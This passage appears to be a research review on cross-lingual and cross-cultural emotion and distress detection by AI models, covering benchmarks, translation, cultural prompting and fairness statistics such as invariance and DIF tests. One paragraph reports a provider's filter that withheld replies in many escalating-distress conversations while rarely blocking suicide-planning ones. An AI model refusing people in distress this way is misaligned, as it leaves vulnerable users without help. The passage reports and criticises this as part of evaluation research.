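An American might wish a friend lots of presents on their birthday, while a Korean might ask whether the friend has had seaweed soup, a traditional birthday dish. A chatbot that took the question literally would miss its warmth. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual, Not Multicultural*, built a test around differences like this. They had GPT-4o translate a widely used set of English conversations about emotional experiences, then rewrote or discarded those that didn't make sense in Korea. This produced 1,280 Korean dialogues, 40 for each of 32 emotions.

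Models had to choose the emotion from the list. These are the percentages they got right:

| Model | English dialogues | Korean dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2 | 41.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 32.7 | 25.7 |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 31.4 | 30.3 |

Every model did worse in Korean, by about 4 points on average. That gap is modest given that no model got even half the answers right in English. Part of it may come from the test itself, because Lee and colleagues rewrote some dialogues and allowed for mixed feelings when they labelled the Korean versions. Two of the researchers settled all the labels by discussion, so the labels reflect their judgement rather than that of a Korean majority.

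They also wrote 80 dialogues about two emotions with no direct English equivalent. *Jeong* is a deep bond that grows through shared experience and mutual care, and *han* combines suffering, resilience and unfulfilled longing. Even when given descriptions of both emotions, no model recognised them more than 17.7 per cent of the time. This may matter less than it appears for a chatbot monitoring for distress, because if it labelled *han* as "sad", it would miss much of the meaning but still detect that the person was suffering.

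EXAONE, a model from the South Korean company LG, was trained on an unusually large amount of Korean text. Three of the other four models recognised emotions in Korean more accurately, but EXAONE's replies scored significantly higher for cultural appropriateness. Recognising emotions and responding to them therefore need separate tests. However, the appropriateness scores came from GPT-4o, an American model that may not be the best judge of Korean manners. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

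Newer work suggests a similar gap between fluent wording and emotional support in Japanese. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) tested how well small models validate people's feelings by acknowledging them and reflecting them accurately. The wording of the Japanese replies often matched human-written examples at least as closely as that of the English replies, but the English replies scored higher on both counts and for warmth. A developer who compared only the wording could easily have concluded that the Japanese replies were just as supportive.

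*SPLIT* (2026) uses crisis scenarios to compare AI replies in English and Ukrainian. Differences between a deployed system's replies in the two languages prompted the study.

### What a platform does with a label

A chatbot can correct a mistaken reading in its next message. A social media platform usually makes one decision about a post, and the writer may never learn why. If a classifier labels a post as despairing or as self-harm, the platform might remove it, show it to fewer people (down-rank it) or send the writer an offer of help. Each action has its own costs:

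| Action | If the label is a false alarm | If the classifier misses real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | A joke or an account of recovery disappears | Vulnerable readers may see harmful content |
| Down-rank it | The writer loses readers, perhaps without knowing | The post keeps spreading |
| Offer help | The writer gets an unnecessary message | The writer gets no help |

Even a correct label can lead to a harmful decision. If a platform removes a post by someone who really is suicidal, the friends who might have replied may never see it.

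Because the costs differ, a platform shouldn't use the same threshold for every action. Let *p* be the probability that the writer is in danger, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of failing to act on a real danger. Acting on the label is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose, for illustration, that an unnecessary offer of help does 1 unit of harm and a missed chance to help does 49. The platform should then offer help whenever the probability is above 2 per cent. If wrongly removing a post does 30 units of harm and wrongly leaving it up does 70, the platform should remove only posts with a probability above 30 per cent. A post at 10 per cent would stay up, and its writer would get an offer of help.

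If the classifier doesn't recognise a local idiom and gives a post a probability of 1 per cent when the true figure is 5, the writer gets no offer of help. If it wrongly classifies a dramatic figure of speech as a threat and gives 35 per cent instead of 5, the platform deletes the post. The same classifier could make both errors in the same language.

A filter can also react to the wrong signs in English conversations. Rein and colleagues found that one model, as its provider served it, returned no reply in 7.5 per cent of the DistressBench conversations. The filter blocked 34.2 per cent of conversations with an escalating pattern, in which people became more agitated, but only 0.8 per cent of those about planning suicide. It isn't clear why, but an evaluation that rewarded refusals would have counted each missing reply as a success.

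### Raters who don't know the slang

Moderation classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, so they can learn the labellers' mistakes. The usual example for emotion is GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 English Reddit comments that Google researchers released in 2020. Raters labelled the comments using 27 emotion categories plus neutral. The raters were reportedly native English speakers in India, whereas Reddit's largest group of users is American.

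People who speak the same language may not know the same slang. A rater who had never heard an American say "I'm dead" about a joke might label the comment as sadness or fear. A classifier trained on enough labels like that would learn to mislabel amusement as distress. Adding more raters from the same place would help little, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

That doesn't prove that the raters' country caused errors in GoEmotions. To find out, researchers would have to give the same comments to raters in India and the United States and compare both sets of labels with what the writers meant. American raters would presumably also have difficulty with posts in Indian English. GoEmotions labels everyday emotions, not suicide risk, so a labeling error wouldn't necessarily put someone in danger.

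### Moderation outside English

There is little direct evidence on how well platforms detect distress in different languages and dialects. The closest are the studies described earlier of Chinese Telegram chats, English-language tweets from seven countries, and Black and White Americans' Facebook posts. They suggest that a platform could miss distress that people only hint at, and miss more of it in some groups than in others. But they tested researchers' own classifiers or general-purpose models, not the systems platforms use.

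Evidence about toxic language can't fill this gap, because toxicity classifiers detect content such as insults, threats and hate speech, and a despairing post may contain none of these. When Dai and colleagues built CEDAR, they removed hate speech and harmful stereotypes with PolyGuard, a moderation tool that covers 17 languages. Such a tool could work perfectly in all 17 and still miss a polite post saying that the writer's family would be better off without them. Recognising stigma is also a different task, so the finding that two models missed more stigmatising conversations in Chinese doesn't show that they would miss more suicidal posts.

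A list of supported languages isn't much reassurance either. In CEDAR, three models that officially supported Swahili got between 8 and 11 per cent of the Swahili text items right, while answering "happiness" every time would have scored 18 per cent. The items were difficult, and the models may have had trouble following the instructions, but a company relying on the official list would not have known that anything was wrong.

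The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish information about their human moderators and the accuracy of their automated moderation for each of the EU's official languages. This is more useful than a list of supported languages, but the requirement doesn't cover Arabic, Hindi, Japanese or Swahili. An overall accuracy figure can also hide poor detection of self-harm. If one post in 1,000 comes from someone in danger, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9 per cent accurate.

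## Whether culture-specific models perform better

Suppose a company finds that its software misses distress more often in Hindi than in English. It could build a separate model for Hindi speakers, or keep its existing model and either fine-tune it (train it further) on Hindi messages or recalibrate its thresholds. It could also tell the model which country the user lives in, or translate every message into English first. These designs need different data and fail in different ways:

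| Design | What developers need | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model | Many labelled messages from the population | It sees too few examples of distress, or learns mostly from news and encyclopedia articles |
| Fine-tuned or recalibrated shared model | Fewer local messages, plus clinical assessments to set a threshold | It learns the quirks of a small sample, or labels better but replies worse |
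| Country named in the prompt | The user's country | It applies a stereotype |
| Translation into English | A translator that copes with slang and informal spelling | The translation loses or softens an idiom |

Few studies compare more than two of these designs, and many change several things at once. When an adapted system scores higher, the gain could come from cultural knowledge, a stronger general model or better translation.

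### Indian phrases for mood

A study from India, *Lost without translation* (Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), seems to favour translation over local models by a wide margin. The researchers, several of whom work at the National Institute of Mental Health and Neuro Sciences (NIMHANS) in Bengaluru, set up a website for mental-health professionals, patients and carers. They asked respondents how someone in a particular state would answer, in the respondent's own language, "How has your mood been for the past two weeks?" From 736 responses, they kept 247 different phrases in 11 languages, including English. Bengali, Hindi and Kannada accounted for 70 per cent.

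The phrases covered four mood states: depression (75 phrases), euphoric mania, an elated state (60); dysphoric mania, an irritable or agitated state (54); and euthymia, or stable mood (58). Models turned each phrase into an embedding. The k-means algorithm then sorted the embeddings into four groups of similar phrases without using the mood labels. The researchers named each group after its most common mood and counted how many phrases were in the group that matched their label.

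They did this under seven conditions, some of them with more than one embedding model. Their main score is about 0 for random sorting and 1 for perfect sorting, and they gave accuracy only for some conditions:

| Form of the phrases | Embedding model | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian languages in Roman letters | Gemini | 0.003 | |
| Indian languages in native script | IndicBERT, built for Indian languages | 0.002 | 31% |
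| English, by Sarvam-M, an Indian language model | Gemini | 0.107 | |
| English, by Sarvam's translation service | Gemini | 0.114 | |
| English, by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini | 0.601 | 80% |
| English, by bilingual psychiatrists | Gemini | 0.616 | 81% |
| The psychiatrists' English, put into Chinese by Qwen | Qwen | 0.671 | 84% |

The 31 per cent is almost the lowest score possible. Each group was named after its most common mood, so any sorting would score at least 30 per cent, the share of phrases about depression. The weakness isn't specific to the Indian model, since Gemini's embeddings of the native-script phrases also scored 0.002.

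Both models may have sorted the phrases by language instead of mood. The study lists IndicBERT's results for 23 phrases. All seven in Kannada, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam, which belong to the same language family, were in the "euthymic" group, and the other 16 were in the "depression" group. The Kannada for "I've been feeling very upset" was therefore grouped with the Kannada for "My mind feels good". Ries and colleagues had found the same effect and had to remove it statistically. The models may still have encoded information about mood, and a classifier trained on labelled phrases might have found it.

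Translation solves this problem partly by putting everything into one language, but the quality of the translation seems to matter a great deal too. Sarvam's translations were also in English and went through the same Gemini embedding model, yet they scored only 0.11. This is the cleanest comparison in the study.

Poor spelling probably explains less. Software produced the native-script versions from Roman letters and made obvious mistakes, turning the Hindi *mann* (mind or heart) into a word for respect and *aisa* (like this) into the names of the letters A, I, S and A. But scores were no better with the original Roman spellings.

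A good translation can also add cultural knowledge. The psychiatrists translated a Kannada phrase that literally means "the head gets very hot" as "I get very worked up". They had interpreted the idiom before the embedding model processed it, so the 81 per cent is partly due to their work.

Shivaprakash and colleagues conclude that current models can't represent mood states directly from Indian languages. Their own results suggest otherwise, because Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the phrases almost as well as psychiatrists did, so it very likely understood most of them. The researchers tested how embeddings cluster and didn't ask a chatbot to name the mood or reply to the person, so the study provides little evidence of how well a chatbot would do.

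The extra translation into Chinese improved accuracy by 3 percentage points, or about seven phrases. But the researchers also switched from Gemini's embedding model to Qwen's for this step and didn't try Qwen's on the English text, so the gain may have come from the embedding model. It didn't come from knowledge of Chinese culture, because the idioms were Kannada.

The phrases are another weakness. About nine in ten came from people who said they were mental-health professionals and were recalling what patients say. Their recollections may be tidier than what patients write. Many of the phrases aren't idioms. For example, *Mann udaas hai* means "My heart is sad". Others don't contain enough information to identify the mood. The psychiatrists gave the same translation, "My mind has been very restless", for a Kannada phrase on the depression list and another on the dysphoric mania list. A clinician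 would distinguish those two patients by how they spoke and behaved.

Translation has helped in related tasks too. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested the small model Llama 3.1 8B on toxic posts and found that it judged English translations better than the originals in six of seven languages with little training data. *L3Cube-MahaEmotions* (2025) found that models labelled emotions in Marathi text more accurately if they first translated it into English. In both cases the model did its own translating, so it gained no new cultural knowledge. The models apparently interpreted the same message better in English.

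### Naming the country

Telling a model where someone lives is the cheapest adaptation, and *CULEMO* offers a fairly direct test of it. Its makers collected 400 questions, such as how you would feel if your parents arranged your marriage without asking you, and put them into Amharic, Arabic, English, German, Hindi and Spanish. At least five people from each of six countries answered with joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority answer counted as correct. Eleven models then answered the same questions. Each prompt began with "You live in" and the country's name, and the makers ran it in English and in the local language. This is how many models did better with each:

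| Country and local language | English prompt better | Local prompt better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, Amharic | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| India, Hindi | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| United Arab Emirates, Arabic | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Germany, German | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Mexico, Spanish | 3 | 7 | 1 |

English gave better results in 35 of the 55 comparisons. The difference was sometimes large. For example, GPT-4 got 54 per cent of the Ethiopian answers right in English but 29 per cent in Amharic.

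Naming the country in the prompt helped much less than writing the prompt in English. *CULEMO* also tested ten of the models without the country name. With English prompts, adding the country raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average for the four commercial models. It lowered accuracy by about 3 points for the six open ones, mainly because the smallest Llama model did far worse. *CULEMO* reports that naming the country improved GPT-4's results in Hindi by 21 points, but its tables give 41 per cent without the country and 40 per cent with it. The small overall effect fits the earlier persona studies, where adding a nationality also helped little.

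The benchmark also rewards models for not naming an emotion. In Germany, 87 per cent of the correct answers were "neutral", so a program that always said "neutral" would have beaten the best model, which scored 72 per cent, without ever detecting distress. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may handle Amharic and Hindi well enough that English prompts no longer give better results.

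### Local training against general ability

Models trained on local posts have done well at detecting depression and suicidal thoughts, but general models can often match them. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven general models on eight datasets in six languages. They compared the results with those reported for earlier models that other researchers had trained on each dataset. They also fine-tuned the four open models on the original posts. The table gives the best F1 score of each kind:

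| Dataset | Earlier local model | General model, no examples | General model, best prompt | Fine-tuned open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, depression | not reported | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Thai, depression | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Thai, suicidal thoughts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Bengali, depression | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Portuguese, suicidal thoughts | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
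| Arabic, suicidal thoughts | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Arabic, depression | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Spanish, suicidal thoughts | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

With a plain prompt, the best general model scored lower than the local one on six of the seven datasets that had a local score. With five solved examples or instructions to reason step by step, it scored higher on five, tied on one and scored lower on one. This comparison slightly favours the general models because the table shows the best of 21 combinations of model and prompt for each dataset, but it still suggests that a better prompt could replace thousands of labelled posts.

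Fine-tuning raised the open models' scores in 29 of 32 cases, by 0.12 on average over all 32. Yet a well-prompted commercial model beat the best fine-tuned one on every dataset. A developer would probably do better with a large general model than a small local one, if patients' privacy and the budget allowed it. The gain from fine-tuning isn't necessarily cultural, because a model trained on posts from one dataset also learns what its labellers counted as depression.

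Raihan and colleagues also translated every dataset into English and back to measure how much damage two translations do. The models still received text in the original languages, such as Thai or Arabic, so this doesn't test software that translates a message and judges the English version. Scores were generally lower, and the researchers link the size of the drop to translation quality. But with step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06, even though the Portuguese posts kept most of their meaning and the Spanish ones kept little. Translation damage would rarely be so uniform, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

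Stronger models can also close much of the gap between languages without any cultural adaptation. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) took 12 English descriptions of imaginary patients, changed only the nationality and language, and generated conversations between each patient and an AI therapist. Five models then read the conversations in pairs and judged which patient was more depressed. GPT-4o mini was right 95 per cent of the time in English and 92 per cent in Bengali. Llama 3 8B fell from 84 per cent to 45, which is below chance. Both models read the same conversations, so the weaker one missed signs of depression that were present in the Bengali text. However, imaginary patients based on English descriptions may use few local idioms, and real Bengali speakers could be harder to judge.

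In *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English*, Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026) collected 432 spoken answers to prompts about sleep, appetite and other symptoms. Annotators explained phrases like "my head dey heavy", which can indicate low energy. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored the severity of symptoms with 94.5 per cent accuracy, while two small models reached 83 and 72 per cent. The researchers credit fine-tuning on local language for the results. But they don't report how GPT-4.1 did before fine-tuning, or on English translations, so it might have scored nearly as well without the Pidgin data. The test set had only 42 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 42 gives 94.5 per cent.

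The best-controlled evidence for adapting a shared model rather than building a separate one comes from speech. Halmai and Gosztolya trained both kinds of model on the same amounts of Mandarin speech. With one or two hours of Mandarin, models first trained on English did significantly better than the separate models on arousal, valence and dominance (how powerful a speaker sounds). With 20 hours, the advantage on valence was no longer significant. Training on English first therefore helps most when local data are scarce.

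### Giving the model cultural notes

A prompt can include more than a country's name. *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) introduces CultureCare, a dataset built from 462 Reddit posts by people from Arabic, Chinese, German and Jewish backgrounds. Annotators from each culture marked 1,729 passages that expressed distress and 1,523 cultural signals in the posts and their replies, such as mentions of strict parents or stigma about therapy.

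The researchers then had three small open models reply to the posts, using four strategies. They told the model to play someone from the writer's culture, gave it guidelines for cross-cultural counselling, gave it the annotators' notes on the post, or combined all three. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5. These are the average scores for cultural awareness:

| Strategy | Aya Expanse 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
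|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3.37 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
| Role-play | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.61 |
| Guidelines | 3.69 | 3.30 | 3.49 |
| Annotators' notes | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| All three | 4.16 | 3.53 | 3.77 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that role-play alone isn't enough. That holds for Aya and Qwen, but role-play raised Llama's cultural awareness more than either the guidelines or the notes did. The combination didn't always help. It left Qwen's score for German posts unchanged and slightly lowered Llama's.

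Evaluators from the four cultures, two per culture, preferred replies written with the notes. They compared the strategies for each model, which gave 12 comparisons on cultural awareness. The combined strategy won eight and the notes alone won four. On emotional support, the guidelines alone also won three comparisons. Role-play alone never won on either measure.

Better translation is unlikely to explain these results, because more than two thirds of the posts were entirely in English, including 131 of the 141 Chinese ones. Even at their best, the larger versions of Llama and Qwen, with about 70 billion parameters, had lower overall scores than Aya, which had 8 billion. CultureCare is therefore the best evidence here that cultural information itself can improve a reply.

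However, someone from the writer's culture had already read each post and marked the important parts. A chatbot answering a new message wouldn't have those notes, and the study doesn't test whether a model could write them itself.

Two psychologists also assessed 200 replies. Both agreed that 80 per cent of the adapted models' replies did not add to the writer's distress, compared with 28 per cent of the top-voted Reddit comments. They considered 88 per cent of the models' replies useful for training therapists, about half of them after minor changes. But they compared the adapted models with Reddit users, not with the same models before adaptation, so an ordinary chatbot might have done just as well.

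### Notes about the right culture and the wrong one

To find out whether cultural notes work because of their content, researchers can give a model notes about the wrong culture. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ArtECulture*, did this with paintings and other artworks. Native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic had chosen the emotion each artwork evoked, and models had to predict the most common choice for each group. The researchers built a collection of notes linking things in the pictures, such as a full moon, to the emotions each group associated with them. The table shows how often the open model Qwen3.6-27B was right, in per cent:

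| Version | English | Chinese | Arabic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 57.6 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Random notes | 57.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 | 49.4 |
| Notes on another culture | 54.9 | 53.6 | 41.7 | 50.1 |
| Notes on the right culture | 58.8 | 63.9 | 44.2 | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuned, no notes | 67.2 | 76.9 | 61.6 | 68.5 |

Notes about the right culture raised overall accuracy by 10.9 points, but notes about the wrong culture raised it by 5.3, so only about half of the gain depended on having the right culture. The rest may have come from the notes showing which emotions are common answers in this dataset, which even random notes would do. Someone comparing only the first and fourth rows would have attributed the whole gain to cultural knowledge.

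Prompt language mattered here too. With no notes provided, writing the instructions for the Chinese task in English instead of Chinese raised accuracy from 38.7 to 49.6 per cent. Switching to English made almost no difference for Arabic.

Fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy, and some of the gain carried over to the images in Dai and colleagues' benchmark, where overall accuracy rose from 29 to 43 per cent. But it made the models' explanations worse and about half as long. Chinese speakers preferred the original model's explanation in 76 per cent of comparisons. A chatbot fine-tuned in the same way might recognise a feeling more often but say something generic about it.

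Looking at art is very different from being in distress, so these percentages can't be applied to triage. The method could be used there, though nobody seems to have done so yet.

### What would separate the explanations

Gains in detecting distress so far seem to come mainly from models' general ability and good translation. Strong models lost little accuracy in Bengali without any adaptation, and weak ones improved by first translating the messages. There is better evidence that cultural knowledge helps when a system has to write a suitable reply. It may also help with detection when someone uses a local idiom, but most of the test messages contained too few idioms to show this.

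A study could separate the three explanations by taking messages from people in one country whose condition clinicians had assessed, and changing one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What a gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| A newer general model against an older one, on the original messages | General ability matters |
| The model's own English translation against the original | The model uses what it knows better in English |
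| A professional's literal translation against the model's own | Better translation matters |
| A translation that explains idioms against a literal one | Knowledge of local idioms matters |
| Notes on this country against equally long notes on another | Cultural knowledge matters |
| Fine-tuning on local messages against as many from another country with the same language | Local examples matter beyond the language |

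Mexico and Spain would suit the last two comparisons because they are different countries with roughly the same language. If notes on Spain raised the score on Mexican messages as much as notes on Mexico did, the developers would have little reason to build a Mexican model, even if the improvement was large.

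## Evaluations that would reveal a mismatch

A company has little reason to run comparisons like these until it knows that its software serves one population worse than another, and an ordinary accuracy test can easily miss that difference. The problem may be what a label means, how a score works or who labelled the test messages, and each needs a different check.

### Distances between labels

To find out whether "depressed" means the same thing in two populations, researchers can ask native speakers in each to rate the word's valence and arousal. The distance between the two average ratings on the circumplex is

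√(Δ*v*² + Δ*a*²),

where Δ*v* is the difference in valence and Δ*a* the difference in arousal. In an invented example, people in one country put their word for "depressed" at a valence of −0.60 and an arousal of −0.30, and people in another put theirs at −0.72 and −0.21. The distance is √(0.12² + 0.09²) = 0.15.

Even if two countries agree perfectly, their groups of raters will be some distance apart, because individual raters vary and a distance can't be negative. Researchers can measure this noise by repeatedly splitting one group into random halves and calculating the distance between them. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4 on each scale, halves of 20 people will be 0.16 apart on average, so a distance of 0.15 between two countries with 20 raters each would not be evidence of a difference. Halves of 100 people will be 0.07 apart on average, and more than 0.14 apart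 only one time in 20, so with 100 raters per country, a distance of 0.15 would probably reflect a real difference. Bann and Bryson's six random samples of tweets were a baseline of this kind.

Some existing surveys are large enough for this. *MICE* (2021) describes one in Singapore and Indonesia, in which native speakers rated the valence and intensity of 20 to 30 emotion words. It received 3,216 responses in Indonesian, 2,128 in English and 1,226 in Chinese. But intensity is not quite the same as arousal, since someone can be intensely sad and barely able to move.

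Existing lexicons are a poor substitute for new ratings. A translated lexicon like the one Cho and colleagues used gives a word and its translation the same score, so the distance between them is always zero. Separately built lexicons can exaggerate the distance. In those that Ries and colleagues used, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, average arousal was 0.58 in English and 0.16 in French. This gap probably comes from how the two teams made their lists, rather than from French emotions being calmer.

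Even a well-measured distance between two groups' ratings doesn't show why they differ, since the groups may use the rating scale differently. It also leaves out the sense of power that distinguishes English "frustration" from its Spanish cognate, and it misses people who express distress without an emotion word.

### Whether a score means the same thing

Clinics mostly work with scores, not single words. A depression score is comparable between populations only if it has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in the same way in each. Researchers usually test this by modelling each answer on a questionnaire as

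answer = intercept + loading × depression + random variation.

The loading is how steeply the answer rises with depression, and the intercept is the answer to expect at a fixed reference level of depression. The test has three levels, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What has to match between groups | What failure could mean for a question about sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Sleep goes with the other symptoms in one group but not in the other |
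| Metric | The loadings | Answers about sleep rise more steeply with depression in one group |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Equally depressed people report worse sleep in one group |

A shared cut-off is hard to justify without the scalar level, because equally depressed people could get different scores.

Zhou, Xu and Rief (2020), in *Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?*, ran this test on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, with 413 students in China and 416 in Germany. They judged each level by a fit index on which 1 is perfect, and treated a drop of more than 0.01 as a failure. The index was 0.962 at the configural level but fell to 0.938 when they required equal loadings, so the questionnaire failed the full metric test. Letting three loadings differ restored the fit. Requiring equal intercepts then lowered the index to 0.913,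 so the questionnaire also failed the full scalar test, and they had to let three intercepts differ as well. The other five questions worked the same way in both countries, and on those five the two groups were about equally depressed.

At the same level of depression, Chinese students were more likely to report a loss of interest and being slowed down or restless, while German students were more likely to report tiredness and poor sleep. The common view that depression in China often shows up as bodily complaints would have predicted the opposite for sleep and tiredness. The average total scores were still close, at 6.99 in China and 6.77 in Germany, perhaps because these differences cancelled out. They would not cancel out in software that relied heavily on what people write about sleep.

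Zhou and colleagues suggest a lower cut-off for the general Chinese population, who may be less willing than students to report emotional symptoms. That may be right, but their data can't support it, because they tested only students and had no diagnoses to check the scores against.

The same questionnaire worked much more consistently across countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Caldichoury, Morales-Asencio and colleagues (2025), in *Factorial invariance of the Spanish version of the PHQ-9*, analysed answers from 12,124 people in 15 countries and found invariance at every level. Everyone answered in Spanish, so some of the mismatch between China and Germany may come from translation. Participants also passed the online survey to one another, often through universities, hospitals and professional associations, so they may have been more alike than the populations of their countries.

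A failed test doesn't always matter in practice. *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9* found that four questions worked differently in the two languages. But including them barely changed the estimated gap in depression between the language groups, which was 1.03 standard deviations using only the five unaffected questions and 1.04 using all nine.

A surprising score doesn't always mean that the measurement is faulty. *Children's social connections, internet usage and mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports extremely high scores on a suicide scale in Kenya and Uganda, and takes them as a sign that the scale isn't comparable across countries. That may be right, but the scores could also be high because the children really were more suicidal.

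Invariance tests can miss underreporting. If everyone in a group plays down every symptom, their answers will still correlate as usual and the group will simply look less depressed. Only an independent diagnosis can reveal this. Arrona-Gómez, Godino-Cruz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,364 doctors and nurses for *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9*, and acknowledge that the lack of an independent diagnosis limits the clinical use of their results.

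### Alarms at the same severity

Invariance tests need several questions, but many distress detectors produce only a single score or alarm. Developers can test these detectors using differential item functioning, a method from educational testing. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces the term to 1979, when Scheuneman called an exam question unbiased if people of equal ability were equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever group they belonged to. By the same standard, equally distressed people should be equally likely to set off an alarm.

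A logistic regression can test this:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*S* + *β*₂*G* + *β*₃*SG*

Here *P* is the probability of an alarm, *S* is the person's true severity, and *G* is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. If *β*₂ and *β*₃ are both zero, the groups are treated alike. Suppose clinicians rate severity from 0 to 10, *β*₀ is −6 and *β*₁ is 1. The table shows the chance of an alarm in group A, and in group B under two kinds of bias:

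| Severity | Group A | Group B if *β*₂ = −1, *β*₃ = 0 | Group B if *β*₂ = 0, *β*₃ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| 7 | 73% | 50% | 40% |
| 9 | 95% | 88% | 77% |

When only *β*₂ differs from zero, the software behaves as if everyone in group B were one point less ill, and lowering the threshold for that group could correct the error. When *β*₃ is negative, the software responds less to severity in group B. No single threshold change would fix that, so the developers would probably have to retrain the software.

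The severity ratings must come from outside the software. If developers used its own distress score as *S*, the evaluation would show no problem for group B, because everyone who scores 6 sets off the alarm regardless of group.

With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so developers should also report their size. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) describes a common convention. If one group has a 50 per cent chance of a correct answer, a difference counts as moderate when an equally able group's chance falls to about 39 per cent, and as large at about 35 per cent. Those limits suit exams better than suicide prevention, where a fall from 50 to 39 per cent would mean missing another 110 people in every 1,000.

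Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2010), in *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*, recommend at least 200 people per group. They also point out that a difference between countries could come from poor translation or a real cultural difference in how people respond, and the regression can't separate the two.

Researchers have begun applying these methods to AI. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) used them on an AI safety benchmark, with models in place of exam candidates, but its logistic model had no interaction term, so it could detect only a constant gap. *FairTree* (2026) adapts a related technique that searches for subgroups where a model behaves differently. This could help when nobody knows in advance whether to divide users by country, language or age.

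### What a pooled figure hides

In the running example, the alarm's recall is 50 per cent in group B, but pooled recall is still about 81 per cent because that group makes up only a tenth of the people at risk. A company should therefore report recall and false alarms separately for each group.

Recall is harder to measure precisely in small groups. A test with 500 people at risk would include only about 50 from group B, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±14 points, so recall in group B could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent. That is enough to show that the software does much worse for group B than for group A, where recall is 84 per cent. But if recall in group B were really 75 per cent, the same test could easily fail to confirm the 9-point gap. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points could take about 385 people at risk from group B, so the company would need to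 recruit a larger proportion of people from group B than it has among its users.

Signed error, the software's score minus the true severity, shows whether the software underestimates or overestimates severity. It averages −1 in group B, whose wording is milder, and +1 in group C, whose members speak more dramatically. A test with equal numbers from both groups would average zero, the same as if the software made no errors. Signed error can also vary with severity, as it did in Xu and Hu's paired test of English and Chinese posts, so developers should report it separately for mild and severe cases.

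### Translated messages and native ones

Developers can test software in a second language with translated messages or with messages originally written in that language. Translations let them change the language while keeping the content the same. But a translated American post still describes distress the way an American would, so software could do well on it and misread local idioms.

Native texts contain those idioms, along with slang and mixed languages. The difficulty is that their writers may also be more or less ill than the English writers, or have different things to write about. Low recall could then come from the sample. Using both kinds of text narrows the possibilities:

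| Translated messages | Native messages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than English | Worse than English | The software handles the language poorly |
| Same as English | Worse than English | It misses local expressions, or the native sample is harder |
| Worse than English | Same as English | The translations are poor |

Clinicians can help with the ambiguous second row by choosing native and English messages of similar severity.

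Real patients' messages are scarce and private, so researchers sometimes invent patients instead. Xu and Abdullah's imaginary patients were a test of the cheapest way to do this in several languages, which is to change only the nationality and language in an English description. There were 12 patients in each language, and the AI therapist interviewed each one in five short sessions, four about single symptoms and one about all four together. The table shows how often each judge picked the more depressed of two patients, leaving out ties:

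| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing nationality and language isn't enough to preserve the signs of depression. The two strongest judges lost 7 to 11 points in Mandarin and Hindi, which supports this a little. But the study has only 66 pairs per language and no significance tests. GPT-4o mini's 9-point drop in Mandarin amounts to six pairs. In Bengali, where the small models did worst, the two strongest lost only about 3 points, so most of the drop there is probably due to weak judges.

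Leaving out ties also inflates some scores. DeepSeek-R1's 98 per cent in English is based on 55 correct answers and one wrong answer, with ten ties left out. Counting ties as failures would lower its scores to 83 per cent in English and 58 per cent in Bengali. Its one English error confused two patients in the same severity category, while 17 of its 22 Bengali errors confused patients in different categories.

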